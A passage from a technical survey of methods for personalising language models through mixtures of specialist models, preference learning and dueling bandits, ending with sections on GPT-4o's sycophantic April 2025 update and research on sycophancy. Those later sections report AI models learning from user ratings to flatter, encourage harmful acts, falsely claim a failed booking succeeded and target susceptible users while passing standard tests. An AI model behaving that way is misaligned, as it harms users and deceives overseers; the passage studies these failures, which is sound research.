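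The two kinds of mixing also differ in how easily one can fit their weights. Suppose the user supplies a text they wrote. Under probability mixing with fixed weights α, the log-likelihood of one token is log(α·p), where p holds the specialists' probabilities for that token. Its curvature along any direction v is

−(v·p)²/(α·p)²,

which is never positive. The log-likelihood of the whole text is therefore concave, and climbing it leads to the best weights.

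The mixture's loss isn't always convex when the data are choices between answers. Suppose each token in the table is a complete answer, β = 1, and the reference model gives all three answers the same probability. If the user picks B over A, the loss on the mixture's implicit reward is log(1 + p_A/p_B). This is 0.11 with all the weight on the second specialist and 0.75 with all of it on the first. With equal weights it is 0.48, which is above the average of those two values, 0.43, so the loss isn't convex. If the user also picks B over C, the total loss is 0.85 with either specialist alone and 0.95 with equal weights. The fit then has two equally good minima, and equal weights give the highest loss. Log-linear mixing gives a convex loss for the same two choices, as shown earlier for fixed weights, and its minimum is 0.60 at equal weights.

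### The Preference Control Model

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Orchestrating LLMs with Different Personalizations*, change the weights at every token. They argue that a merge with fixed weights can wash out humour, for example when the user wants a poem that is also harmless and non-technical. Their gate, the Preference Control Model, reads the prompt, the text so far and a preference stated in words, ξ. The next token comes from

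π(y_t | x, y_<t, ξ) = Σ_k α_k(x, y_<t, ξ) π_k(y_t | x, y_<t).

The experiments reproduced the set-up of Personalized Soups, with six specialists based on Tulu-7B and eight combinations of three preferences each. The gate is a 160-million-parameter language model whose last layer outputs three weights instead of a score for every word in the vocabulary. Training updates only the gate, not the specialists.

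Training uses three reward models, one for each preference. The mixture generates a response, and each reward model scores both that response and a reference response. The logistic function converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that the generated response beats the reference, which makes results from reward models with different scales comparable. The reward is the average of the three probabilities.

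The training algorithm, REBEL, draws two responses, y₁ and y₂, from the current mixture π_old. It then adjusts the gate to minimise the average of

(η [log(π(y₁)/π_old(y₁)) − log(π(y₂)/π_old(y₂))] − [r(y₁) − r(y₂)])².

If η is 0.5 and the first response has a reward 0.2 higher than the second, the error is zero when the odds of the first response against the second have risen by a factor of e^0.4, about 1.5. A perfect fit would make the new policy proportional to π_old exp(r/η), which is the earlier formula for an optimal policy with the current mixture as the reference. The gate can usually move the mixture only partway towards that policy, because it can reweight the specialists but not change them.

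GPT-4 compared the methods in pairs on 50 prompts with each of the eight combinations. The gated mixture had an average win rate of 62.0%. A single 7-billion-parameter model trained on all eight combinations had 60.9%, Personalized Soups had 55.9%, and the base model with the preferences in its prompt had 54.5%.

The gated mixture's lead over the single model is doubtful. The win rates leave out ties, so two methods' rates against each other should add up to 100%. They do for every pair of baselines but for none of the pairs that include the mixture. For example, the mixture beats the prompted model 61.1% of the time and loses to it 46.4% of the time. If the baselines' win rates against the mixture are correct, the mixture's average falls to 59.4%, below the single model's. Even on the published figures, the mixture wins only 49.2% of its direct comparisons with the single model.

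Zhou and colleagues also varied the mixing and the training:

| Version | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Equal weights, logits | 54.6% |
| Equal weights, probabilities | 56.5% |
| Gate trained with REBEL on the raw rewards | 54.5% |
| Gate trained with another algorithm, PPO | 58.9% |
| Gate trained with REBEL on the rescaled rewards | 62.0% |

Zhou and colleagues suggest that adding logits does worse because logits aren't normalised, but that can't be the reason, since adding a constant to all of one specialist's logits leaves the mixture unchanged. Adding the logits instead of averaging them would make the mixture more confident, but it wouldn't change the most likely token, which is the one they always took. The two-point gap is small enough to be due to chance.

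Training the gate gives a larger gain, but this doesn't show that the weights need to change from token to token. The table doesn't include results for the best fixed weights for each combination, which might achieve much of the same improvement over equal weights.

As with any mixture of outputs, computation and memory grow with the number of specialists. The gate adds less than 1% to the computation. Zhou and colleagues reply that a merged model can serve only one combination of preferences, while the same six specialists can serve requests for all eight combinations in one batch. But a merged adapter can be as small as any other LoRA adapter, and *S-LoRA* can serve thousands of them together, so this advantage is smaller than it seems.

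The method needs only the specialists' output probabilities, so their parameters can remain private. The specialists can have different architectures, but they must use the same tokens so that their probabilities can be added. The system does not learn from a user's choices. The user has to state the preference, and training gives the three parts equal importance. A developer could presumably replace the equal average with reward weights from a regression, but would then have to train the gate on many different weightings.

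### Mixture-of-experts DPO

Training the gate on comparisons requires a model of how the experts produce a choice. Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*, assume that one expert's standard governs each comparison, and that the gate gives the probability of each standard:

P(y_w preferred to y_l | x) = Σ_k w_k(x) σ(r_k(x,y_w) − r_k(x,y_l)).

The usual Bradley–Terry model would add up the weighted rewards before applying σ. Suppose two experts have equal weights, and the first scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one while the second scores it 1 point below. The first expert gives the choice a probability of 88% and the second 27%, so the mixture predicts 57%. Adding up the weighted rewards gives a gap of 0.5 and a prediction of 62%. The sum describes someone who weighs both brevity and warmth every time, while the mixture describes someone who judges by brevity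 on some occasions and by warmth on others.

Training alternates between two steps. The first estimates each expert's responsibility for a choice, which is its share of the predicted probability. In the example, the responsibilities are 0.88/(0.88 + 0.27) = 77% and 23%. The second step trains each expert with a form of the DPO loss that weights each choice by the expert's responsibility for it. This step also trains the gate to predict the responsibilities from the prompt. In the simpler version, Mix-DPO, the weights don't depend on the prompt, and each new weight is the expert's average responsibility.

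Bohne and colleagues prove, under standard assumptions, that this procedure converges to a stationary point, which may not be the best solution. For a frozen library with fixed weights, the predicted probability is linear in w, so its negative logarithm is convex and every local minimum is a global minimum. A softmax gate does not have this guarantee, because its loss is a difference between two convex functions of the gate's outputs, which need not be convex.

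They tested the gated version on GPT-2, with one output layer for each of two experts. They trained it to write positive reviews of films and books, using 25,000 comparisons for each. The gate was a linear classifier that could initially tell film prompts from book prompts about 65% of the time. On a positivity scale from 0 to 1, the gated model scored 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for ordinary DPO. When the gate was frozen after its initial training, the scores were 0.638 and 0.709. Both kinds of prompt called for positive reviews, so the experiment tests whether a gate helps with different subjects, not with conflicting preferences. The second output layer also gave the model more parameters than the DPO baseline had.

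A test of Mix-DPO did use different goals: positive, informative and grammatical film reviews. The three experts' average responsibilities ended up between 0.31 and 0.35, close to equal, so the experts had barely specialised. The mixture scored 0.326 for informativeness, lower than ordinary DPO (0.363) and each of its own experts (the lowest scored 0.342). If the mixture had picked one expert for each whole review, as in the theory, its average score would have fallen between the experts' scores. Presumably the system averaged the experts at each token instead, so a review could switch between them halfway through a sentence.

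Bohne and colleagues propose giving the gate information about the user as well, making the weights w_k(x,u). The poster *Mixture of Experts-Direct Preference Optimization*, by Bohne, Polak and colleagues, describes a test with four types of user, who cared about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness or instruction-following. GPT-4 made the choices on 10,000 prompts for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The poster reports higher win rates than DPO but gives no figures.

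### Boss LLM and no-regret weights

A system can also adjust its weights after every prompt without assuming anything about where the prompts come from. The standard method is exponential weights. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes it in general form. With equal starting weights it is

w_k ∝ exp(−η L_k),

where L_k is expert k's total loss so far. If η is 0.5 and two experts have losses of 4 and 6, their weights are 73% and 27%. For suitable losses, the regret against the best single expert is at most (log K)/η, however long the process runs. With 20 experts and η = 1 this is 3.0.

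A system can have low total regret and still perform poorly on one kind of prompt. If 90% of the prompts are about code, a system that always follows the best coding expert can have low total regret even if that expert writes bad letters. *Boss LLM* (Feng, Khare and colleagues, 2025) extends exponential weights to guarantee low regret against every expert in every category of prompt. A prompt can belong to several categories, so the system can't simply keep separate weights for each one.

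*Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization* (2021) shows how such a guarantee can work. The algorithm places exponential weights on the objectives, so those with the largest accumulated losses count most in the next decision. If each objective is the regret against one expert in one category, 20 experts and ten categories make 200 objectives, and the algorithm keeps the largest of these regrets low.

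*Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) describes a related method in which language models vote on an answer, and those that have predicted better get more voting power. This works for questions with a correct answer, because one can check every expert's answer. When a user instead picks one of two replies, the choice reveals much less about the specialists that wrote neither.

The best single expert is also a modest standard for someone who wants a mixture. *Soft-Bayes* (2019) competes with the best fixed probability mixture instead, which is possible because the log-likelihood is concave. After each token of an observed text, it multiplies expert k's weight by

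1 − η + η p_k/M,

where p_k is the expert's probability for that token and M is the mixture's. In the earlier example, if the user's text continues with A, p is 0.50 for the first specialist and 0.05 for the second, and M is 0.275. With η = 0.1, equal weights become 0.54 and 0.46. The total regret after T tokens is at most 2√(TK log K) + log K. For 20 specialists and 10,000 tokens, that is 0.16 per token. It would suit a user who has written a lot and wants the model to sound similar, but a person's own writing may not resemble the answers they like to read.

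### Mixture-of-Facets

A gate can also read the user's history and ignore the current prompt. Park (2026), in *MoF*, does this deliberately so that the weights reflect lasting tastes rather than the topic of the question. The system, Mixture-of-Facets, doesn't mix policies. A commercial model writes eight candidate answers, and a small network scores them with seven shared "facet heads", which play the role of base rewards. The score of an answer is

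α_1 ψ_1(x,y) + α_2 ψ_2(x,y) + α_3 ψ_3(x,y),

where the three heads are the ones that the gate ranks highest for this user. The system returns the answer with the highest score, as in best-of-N sampling. A similar network selects which of the user's past items go into the prompt.

To set the weights, an encoder converts up to 128 past items into vectors, and a second network combines these into one vector for the user. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites that vector so that most entries are zero, which is meant to bring out the part that concerns preferences. The gate applies one linear layer, keeps the three largest outputs and takes their softmax. Setting the weights for a new user takes a single pass through these networks, without a regression.

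Park trained the system on 100 users and tested it on 50 others in each of three runs, with GPT-3.5 writing the answers. The tasks came from LaMP, a benchmark made from people's past texts and labels. The main rival was HYDRA, which also scores candidates but trains a separate scoring head for each user:

| Measure | No personal data | HYDRA | Mixture-of-Facets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film tags, accuracy | 42.0% | 59.3% | 62.7% |
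| Product ratings, average error | 0.500 | 0.393 | 0.300 |
| News headlines, word overlap | 0.147 | 0.183 | 0.199 |

Across all ten measures, Mixture-of-Facets had an average rank of 1.4 among 16 methods and variants, compared with 3.5 for HYDRA, but the samples are small. All the film-tag accuracies are multiples of 1/150, which suggests one question per user. If so, Mixture-of-Facets answered 94 questions correctly and HYDRA answered 89. Removing the gate lowered the Mixture-of-Facets score to 90 correct answers, so this task gives only weak evidence that the gate helps.

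A test on 1,000 new users gives firmer evidence for the system as a whole. Mixture-of-Facets correctly predicted 57.7% of film tags, compared with 50.8% for the best version that only put relevant past items in the prompt. The test didn't include HYDRA. The advantage shrank when GPT-4o mini wrote the answers: Mixture-of-Facets tied with HYDRA on film tags, and its average rating error of 0.327 was no better than the 0.320 that GPT-4o mini achieved with no personal data.

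The saving in storage is clearer. HYDRA needs about 2.26 megabytes per user, or 2.26 terabytes for a million users, while the number of parameters in Mixture-of-Facets doesn't grow with the number of users. Mixture-of-Facets still has to store each user's history, or at least the three weights computed from it.

### The price of a flexible gate

With 20 specialists, a fixed weight vector has 20 parameters. A linear gate that reads a prompt as 768 numbers has 15,380, and the Preference Control Model has 160 million. A few dozen choices from one user can't determine that many parameters, so each gate described above learned instead from reward models, 50,000 comparisons or the histories of 100 people. Such a gate learns how context usually changes what people want, which may differ from how it changes what a particular user wants.

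Some systems therefore give the gate both the user and the prompt as input. *Group Preference Collapse in Personalized Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) stores a set of learned factors for each user, and shared routers combine them with each question to set weights over LoRA experts. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses a router that only selects persona adapters, at strengths the developer fixed beforehand, and updates the selection before each response.

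When the relevant contexts are few and easy to recognise, a developer can keep the convex regression. Let c(x) be a short list of context features, such as one for work and one for home, and let the mixture weights be λ(x) = Λc(x), where Λ is a matrix with a column of weights for each context. The score λ(x)·Δ is linear in the entries of Λ, so the pairwise logistic loss is still convex. The normaliser still cancels because λ(x) depends only on the prompt, which both answers share, but it would not cancel if the weights changed with each token. None of the gates above uses this linear form, but the result follows from the earlier derivation.

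For 20 specialists and two contexts, Λ has 40 entries, and each context's column is fitted only to the choices the user made in that context. Splitting λ(x) into a shared vector and a correction for each context, with a stronger penalty on the corrections, would let choices made in one context inform the weights for the other. The user in the opening example would then get brief answers at work and warm ones at home, and the model would predict 90% of their choices, up from 50%.

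This depends on recognising the context. If the system could distinguish the work context from the home context only 65% of the time, the initial accuracy of Bohne and colleagues' classifier on films and books, it would correctly predict about 62% of this user's choices. EXACT handles context another way, by retrieving similar past questions.

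## CODuel and T-POP: learning while choosing which answers to show

The methods described so far mostly fit a user's weights to comparisons that have already been collected. A new chatbot user has made none, so the system has to collect them by showing answers and asking which is better. Its choice of answers limits what it can learn, because it gets no feedback on the ones it doesn't show. Each poor answer it shows also makes the chatbot less useful to the user.

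### Dueling bandits and regret

Researchers study this trade-off as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's payoff. In a dueling bandit, it picks two arms and sees only which one wins. For a chatbot, an arm can be a specialist, a mixture or an instruction, and a duel compares two of the resulting answers.

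If U is how much the user likes an answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, the strong regret of showing a pair is

r = 2U_best − U₁ − U₂,

where U_best belongs to the best answer the system could have shown. Suppose a worked example is worth 1.0 to a student, a numbered procedure 0.9 and a formal proof 0.4. Showing the first two has a regret of 0.1, and showing the last two has a regret of 0.7. The two answers have to differ, so even a system that knows the student perfectly can't get below 0.1.

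The regret bounds for logistic regression concerned how well a system predicts choices. Regret here depends on how much the user likes the answers shown, so a system could predict every choice correctly and still have high regret by always offering two answers the user dislikes. Keeping this regret low requires both showing answers that already look good (exploitation) and trying others in case they are better (exploration). PReF's rule for selecting questions only explores, because it ignores how much the user will like the answers.

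### A belief over known types of user

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proposed an early method for picking one policy from a fixed library. Before deployment, the system runs every policy on every known type of task, which in personalisation is a type of user, and records the results. With a new user, it keeps a probability for each type and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every interaction.

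For example, suppose there are two equally likely types of user, and the first policy succeeds with 90% of type A users and 30% of type B users. If it fails, the probability that the user is type B rises from 50% to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1), or 87.5%. The system now has good reason to try the policy that suits type B, although it has never run that policy for this user. A standard bandit method would have learned only about the policy that failed. In a simulated search with 68 policies, several versions of Bayesian Policy Reuse settled on an answer in about 15 attempts.

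One test involved a bank's automated telephone service with 20 language models for understanding and answering callers. The service had to find the model that suited each caller over repeated calls. When it failed to understand a caller, the caller became frustrated, then annoyed, then angry, and might hang up at any point. Rosman and colleagues compared three kinds of feedback across 1,000 simulated calls. Regret was lowest when the system could follow the caller's changing mood, higher when it saw only the rewards along the way, and highest when it saw only whether the call succeeded. All three versions eventually reached zero regret, so the main benefit of richer feedback was fewer bad calls early on.

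Several rules can turn the belief into a choice. A simple one draws a type at random according to the belief and uses the best policy for that type, so it explores when the belief is uncertain. Another, the knowledge gradient, adds a bonus for the information the next result would provide. However, the printed formula averages the updated beliefs over the possible results before picking the best policy. That average always equals the current belief, so the bonus is zero. The formula should instead pick the best policy for each possible result and then average.

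### CODuel's prior from finished sessions

Bayesian Policy Reuse needs to know the types in advance, whereas CODuel, short for "collaborative dueling", starts with no preference data and learns what users are like as they come and go. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) built it for a tutoring chatbot whose six personas are different system prompts for the same model. One writes proofs, one works through examples, one asks leading questions, one explains by analogy, one writes a short cheat-sheet, and one gives numbered steps with some encouragement. Each student asks 24 questions, chooses between two answers to each, and then leaves for good.

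CODuel gives persona p on question q the utility

u(p,q) = a_p + b g(p,q),

where g(p,q) is another model's rating of how well the persona's style suits the question. The six offsets a_p and the weight b describe the student. CODuel therefore learns seven numbers per student, and for fixed ratings the fit is the convex logistic regression from earlier. The ratings depend only on the question and a description of each style, so the system can choose two personas first and generate only their answers.

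The prior for a new student is a mixture of Gaussians fitted to the finished sessions, plus a broad component for students unlike any seen before. After n sessions, the broad component keeps a weight of at least 20/(20 + n), which is 50% after 20 sessions and about 5% after 350. During a session, CODuel updates each Gaussian after every choice and gives more weight to those that predicted the choices well.

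The earlier Gaussian update for brevity and warmth illustrates the benefit of such a prior. Suppose a new user makes one choice with Δ = (2, 0), picking the briefer of two equally warm answers. Starting from a mean of zero and the identity matrix as covariance, the mean moves to (0.5, 0), so the choice gives no information about warmth. Suppose instead that earlier users who liked brevity tended to dislike warmth, so the learned covariance has −0.8 off the diagonal. The same choice then moves the mean to (0.5, −0.4).

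This helps only if the new user resembles the earlier ones. CODuel therefore runs a second learner that treats every student separately, and compares the two learners' predictions on finished sessions. Under an "evidence gate", the shared prior is used to choose the answers only if at least eight sessions have finished and the prior's average advantage exceeds half a standard error.

### Paying for information

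CODuel scores each pair by adding its immediate expected regret to the expected regret for the rest of the session, averaged over the user's two possible choices. Suppose a student is equally likely to be one of two types. The first values a proof at 1, a cheat-sheet at 0.8 and a worked example at 0. The second values the example at 1, the cheat-sheet at 0.8 and the proof at 0. Choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the difference in value multiplied by 4.

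Showing the proof and the cheat-sheet has an expected regret of 0.7, while showing the proof and the example has an expected regret of 1.0. But the second pair separates the types much better, so the best next pair then has an expected regret of 0.22, compared with 0.37 after the first pair. The extra regret of 0.3 is therefore made up for if at least two more questions follow. On the last question of a session, the rule shows the pair with the lowest expected regret.

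This planning made almost no difference. On the students used for development, it lowered excess regret by 0.5% compared with always showing the pair that looked best, which could be due to chance. Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, found something similar with 400 persona prompts per user and ten simulated comparisons per request. Their system compares the candidate it currently rates highest with another chosen for the information it should provide. Choosing the second candidate at random lowered scores of 0.63 to 0.78 by only 0.005 to 0.020. Showing a strong candidate beside almost any alternative seems to provide much of the exploration these systems need.

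### CODuel on simulated students

Puech and colleagues tested CODuel on three groups of 350 simulated students, none of whom they had used in designing it. The first group followed eight new handwritten profiles, such as an engineer with a deadline. Each student in the second had a different combination of seven traits, and those in the third also had two quirks, such as disliking numbered lists. A language model played the students. The score is the share of random pairs' excess regret that a method removes, where excess regret leaves out the unavoidable cost of showing a second-best answer:

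| Method | New profiles | Traits | Traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fixed pair for everyone | 5 | 17 | 22 |
| CODuel without earlier users' data | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| CoLSTIM (learns each user alone) | 33 | 28 | 28 |
| HierTS (learns the average user) | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| COLDB (groups similar users) | 22 | 38 | 38 |
| CODuel | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| Best fixed pair for each user, in hindsight | 76 | 66 | 68 |
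| Per-user oracle, in hindsight | 85 | 81 | 82 |

The oracle uses the same kind of model as CODuel but knows each student's best parameters from the first question. CODuel achieves 54% to 57% of the oracle's score. It removes 34% to 36% of the total regret, including the unavoidable part. The best fixed pair for each student does far better than CODuel while ignoring the questions, so most of the remaining loss probably comes from not knowing the student early enough.

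Much of CODuel's advantage comes from using earlier users' data, and this benefit grows as sessions accumulate. Excess regret was 14% to 16% lower than without that data among the first quarter of students, and 27% to 31% lower among the last quarter. The benefit also depends on how the data is used. HierTS, which pulls new students towards an average, did worse on the new profiles than learning each student from scratch. CODuel's prior also captures how students differ from the average. A single Gaussian with a learned covariance worked as well for this prior as the full mixture.

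A library of known types did not transfer well to new students. Puech and colleagues gave a reference method the eight development profiles in full, so it only had to identify which one a student followed. It scored 54 on new questions from those profiles, the same as CODuel, but only 23 to 33 on new students. Bayesian Policy Reuse may have the same problem, because it can assign probabilities only to types already in its library.

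In a control simulator whose users shared no structure, the prior raised excess regret by 13% without the gate. With the gate, excess regret stayed within 1% of that from learning each user alone. The other methods that pool users' data did 48% to 207% worse than learning alone. A second control removed shared structure by shuffling the persona labels separately for each simulated student. CODuel again stayed within 1% of learning alone, but it did so with or without the gate, so only the first control shows that the gate is useful.

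To check the simulated students, two of the authors judged 204 comparisons from the same written profiles. The simulated choices matched one author's 74.0% of the time and the other's 73.0%, while the two authors matched each other 69.6% of the time. The simulation therefore judges from a profile about as well as a person does. But this doesn't establish that real students would choose the same way, and one of the authors had written the profiles. CODuel also came first when a different model simulated the students, with scores of 53 to 59. Neither test measured learning, and students may not learn best from the style they prefer.

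The averages combine very different results for individual students. CODuel scored 61 for a humanities graduate who wanted to be asked questions, but 29 for a student retaking the course, barely better than CoLSTIM's 25.

### T-POP: one user, from scratch

T-POP uses no data from other users and has no library. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T-POP*, train a small neural network to predict one user's reward from the text of an answer, and use it to steer a frozen language model. At each step, the system considers about 40 to 80 likely tokens and picks the one with the highest

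π(token | text so far) + ω r(text so far + token),

where r is the learned reward and ω sets how strongly it counts. The system writes two answers this way. The first follows the current reward, while the second adds a bonus for tokens whose reward is uncertain. The bonus is a neural-network version of PReF's uncertainty measure. After the user picks an answer, the system retrains the network on all the choices so far.

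The formula adds the reward to a token's probability, whereas the optimal policy described earlier adds it to the log-probability. A token with a probability of 2% therefore leads one with 0.01% by only about 0.02, instead of 5.3 with log-probabilities, so a slightly higher reward can reverse their order. Only the limit on candidates keeps very unlikely tokens out, which may be why performance fell when Qu and colleagues raised the limit from the top 40 tokens to the top 80.

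In the main tests, GPT-4o simulated users who wanted creative, verbose, concise or uplifting answers, and each user made 100 choices. A separate reward model scored the results. Scores rose steeply over the first 20 choices and peaked after 40 to 60. In one test of concise answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stating the preference in the prompt scored 0.44, while T-POP scored 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end. Across three models, T-POP scored on average 14.7% higher than Amulet, a steering method that receives the preference in words, though the two were nearly tied on Llama.

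A test with false feedback casts doubt on what these scores measure. An untrained reward network scored 0.451, and training on unaltered choices raised this to 0.656. When the experimenters reversed 30% of the choices at random, the score fell only to 0.649, which they interpret as robustness. But reversing half of the choices removes essentially all information about the user, and the score was still 0.610. Even with 90% reversed, which should have taught the system the opposite taste, the score was 0.493. Much of the improvement in this test therefore seems to come from something other than the user's preferences. The test covered only one preference and one model, so it doesn't show how far this applies to the other results.

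T-POP is also slow, taking 23 seconds per query compared with 11 for Amulet, and it needs the model's token probabilities, whereas CODuel works with any model that accepts a system prompt. T-POP's advantage is that it isn't limited to a predefined set of styles. It would suit the first users of a service, when there is no earlier users' data to draw on, or people with unusual tastes. But a developer who has data from past sessions would give up useful evidence by using T-POP, because it starts each user from nothing.

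### Selecting one specialist or mixing several

CODuel shows one persona's answer at a time, which amounts to putting all the mixture weight on one member of the library. This takes less computation than mixing and avoids the problems with adding logits token by token. CODuel can also change style between questions, but it can't combine qualities in one answer unless a single persona already has them all.

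Suppose a user cares equally about brevity and warmth. The model can produce three answers, with rewards for brevity and warmth of (1, 0) for a brief, cold one, (0, 1) for a long, warm one, and (0.8, 0.8) for one that is fairly brief and fairly warm. All three are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The brevity specialist produces the first answer 88% of the time, which gives the user an average reward of 0.54, and the warmth specialist gives the same average. Log-linear mixing of the two specialists over whole responses, with equal weights, produces the third answer 91% of the time and raises the average to 0.77.

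Selection therefore suits a library whose members are complete styles, as with the tutors, while mixing is better when each member represents one of several qualities the user wants at once. A developer could also add a few ready-made mixtures to a bandit as extra arms. The system would then compare whole answers from each mixture, including any faults that token-by-token mixing causes, instead of relying on weights fitted to other answers.

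### Changing tastes and missing choices

CODuel assumes that a student's preferences stay fixed during a session and that the population doesn't change. Qu and colleagues leave long-term changes in taste to future work. Ordinary logistic regression adapts slowly because it counts old choices as much as new ones. If a user favours brief answers for 400 choices and then favours long ones just as consistently, on similar pairs, the brevity weight changes sign only after another 400 choices.

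One remedy is to reduce the weight of every old choice by 2% each time a new one arrives. The estimate then changes sign after about 35 choices. However, the total weight of past choices never exceeds 50, so the estimates stay noisier even if the user's taste is stable. Discounting suits lasting changes in taste better than switches between contexts. If a user wants brevity at work and warmth at home, choices made in one context would keep displacing those made in the other, so separate weights for each context would work better.

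A system can notice a change only if it keeps getting feedback. T-POP can stop showing pairs once it has learned enough, which spares the user from reading two answers but means it gets no more comparisons. Showing an occasional pair would be a reasonable compromise. Many users will also ignore the request to choose. If they do so at random, the system still learns, but more slowly, and borrowing from earlier users helps. With sessions of only three questions, CODuel's advantage over learning from each user alone was still about 30%, except when choices were unusually noisy. But a user may leave without choosing because both answers were bad, so a system that learns only from recorded choices misses some of its worst failures.

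Ratings of single answers can reveal such failures, but they are harder to compare. A low rating may mean that the style was wrong, the question was hard or the user is strict, and it gives no direct evidence about answers the user didn't see. Difficulty and strictness cancel out when a user chooses between two answers to the same question, but a model of ratings has to estimate them.

*Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2026) uses "satisfied" or "not satisfied" ratings to choose among language models with different costs. Its system limits how often the user gets a bad answer, for example by requiring at least 80% satisfactory answers with 95% probability. It keeps a running deficit, which measures how far it has fallen behind this target. Apart from a safety margin, each bad answer raises the deficit four times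 as much as a good one lowers it. As the deficit grows, the system favours models more likely to satisfy the user over cheaper ones. In simulations with these targets, the system met the requirement in almost every trial, while versions without the deficit or the margin almost never did.

Low average regret doesn't protect users in this way, because one person can still get a run of bad answers. But the guarantee requires a fallback model known to satisfy the user more than 80% of the time, and a developer can hardly know that about a new user. The constants in the proof also make the safety margin so large that the padded target is below 100% only when there are more than about 5,500 requests. Few people are likely to rate that many answers, and Anjarlekar and colleagues also assume that the user's preferences don't change during that time.

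## GPT-4o's April 2025 update: what user feedback can reward

Learning weights from a user's choices assumes that the answer a user picks is the better one for that user. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The update did well in tests with users, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. GPT-4o was one model for everyone, with no library or mixture weights, but the episode shows that users can approve of answers that are bad for them.

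### What OpenAI changed and what its tests missed

OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, changed how the model used memory, and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

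A modest change in weighting can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.5 below a frank one on the main signal and 1 above it on user ratings. The frank answer leads by 0.2 when the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the flattering one leads by 0.1 when they are 0.6 and 0.4. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, this change raises the optimal policy's share of flattering answers from 12% to 73%.

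OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI overruled them because the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". Those user trials were a poor check on the update because they relied partly on thumbs ratings, the same signal that the update had just added to training. They also used side-by-side preferences, the kind of data used to learn the weights for a library of specialist models.

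In this early assessment of its own update, OpenAI doesn't say how much each change contributed. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

### An earlier warning from simulated users

Five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had produced more extreme behaviour in simulations. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training then made highly rated replies more likely. It learned something harmful in all four settings:

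- In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or become violent.
- When a booking failed without the user seeing the error, it claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed strongly with even the most extreme views.

In the booking case, even a careful user who can't see the error will prefer the message that reports success, and asking them to compare two messages wouldn't help.

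In a further test of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Countermeasures helped only partly. Harmful behaviour persisted even when safety examples made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often reduced the problem, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and instead tried to discourage the user in subtler ways.

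Williams and colleagues designed their simulated users to reward harm, and they call the advice setting unrealistic. The experiments therefore show what training can exploit if such users exist, but not how common such users are. The researchers expect separate adapters for each user to make the problem worse, though they didn't test this.

### Does personalisation increase sycophancy?

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot conversations from 38 students. They asked five models for advice on ten conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. Adding a memory profile of the student raised the rate of sycophantic answers by an estimated 45 percentage points for Gemini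 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for GPT-5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. For the three affected models, adding the students' full conversations raised the rate by only 12, 2 and 4 points. The profiles came with an instruction to personalise, which may have mattered more than the facts in them.

Memory systems can also lose corrections. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, simulated users who expressed a misconception in one conversation, then asked the model a related question. When GPT-5.2 could see the whole conversation, it switched to the user's wrong answer on 5.7% of the moral questions it had answered correctly without any history. With Mem0, a system that stores short extracts, it switched on 41.2%. On science questions the rate rose only from 1.1% to 3.5%. The extracts tended to keep the user's belief and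 drop the assistant's objections. But when the stored belief was correct, memory fixed 72% to 87% of wrong answers to moral questions.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from synthetic users, written to invite agreement. Placing the user's profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference. Failure rates depend heavily on the test, and in *PersistBench* (2026) most models endorsed the user's stored beliefs nearly every time. Developers may also overlook the problem, because existing memory benchmarks mainly test whether a system retrieves the right facts, according to *MemSyco-Bench* (2026).

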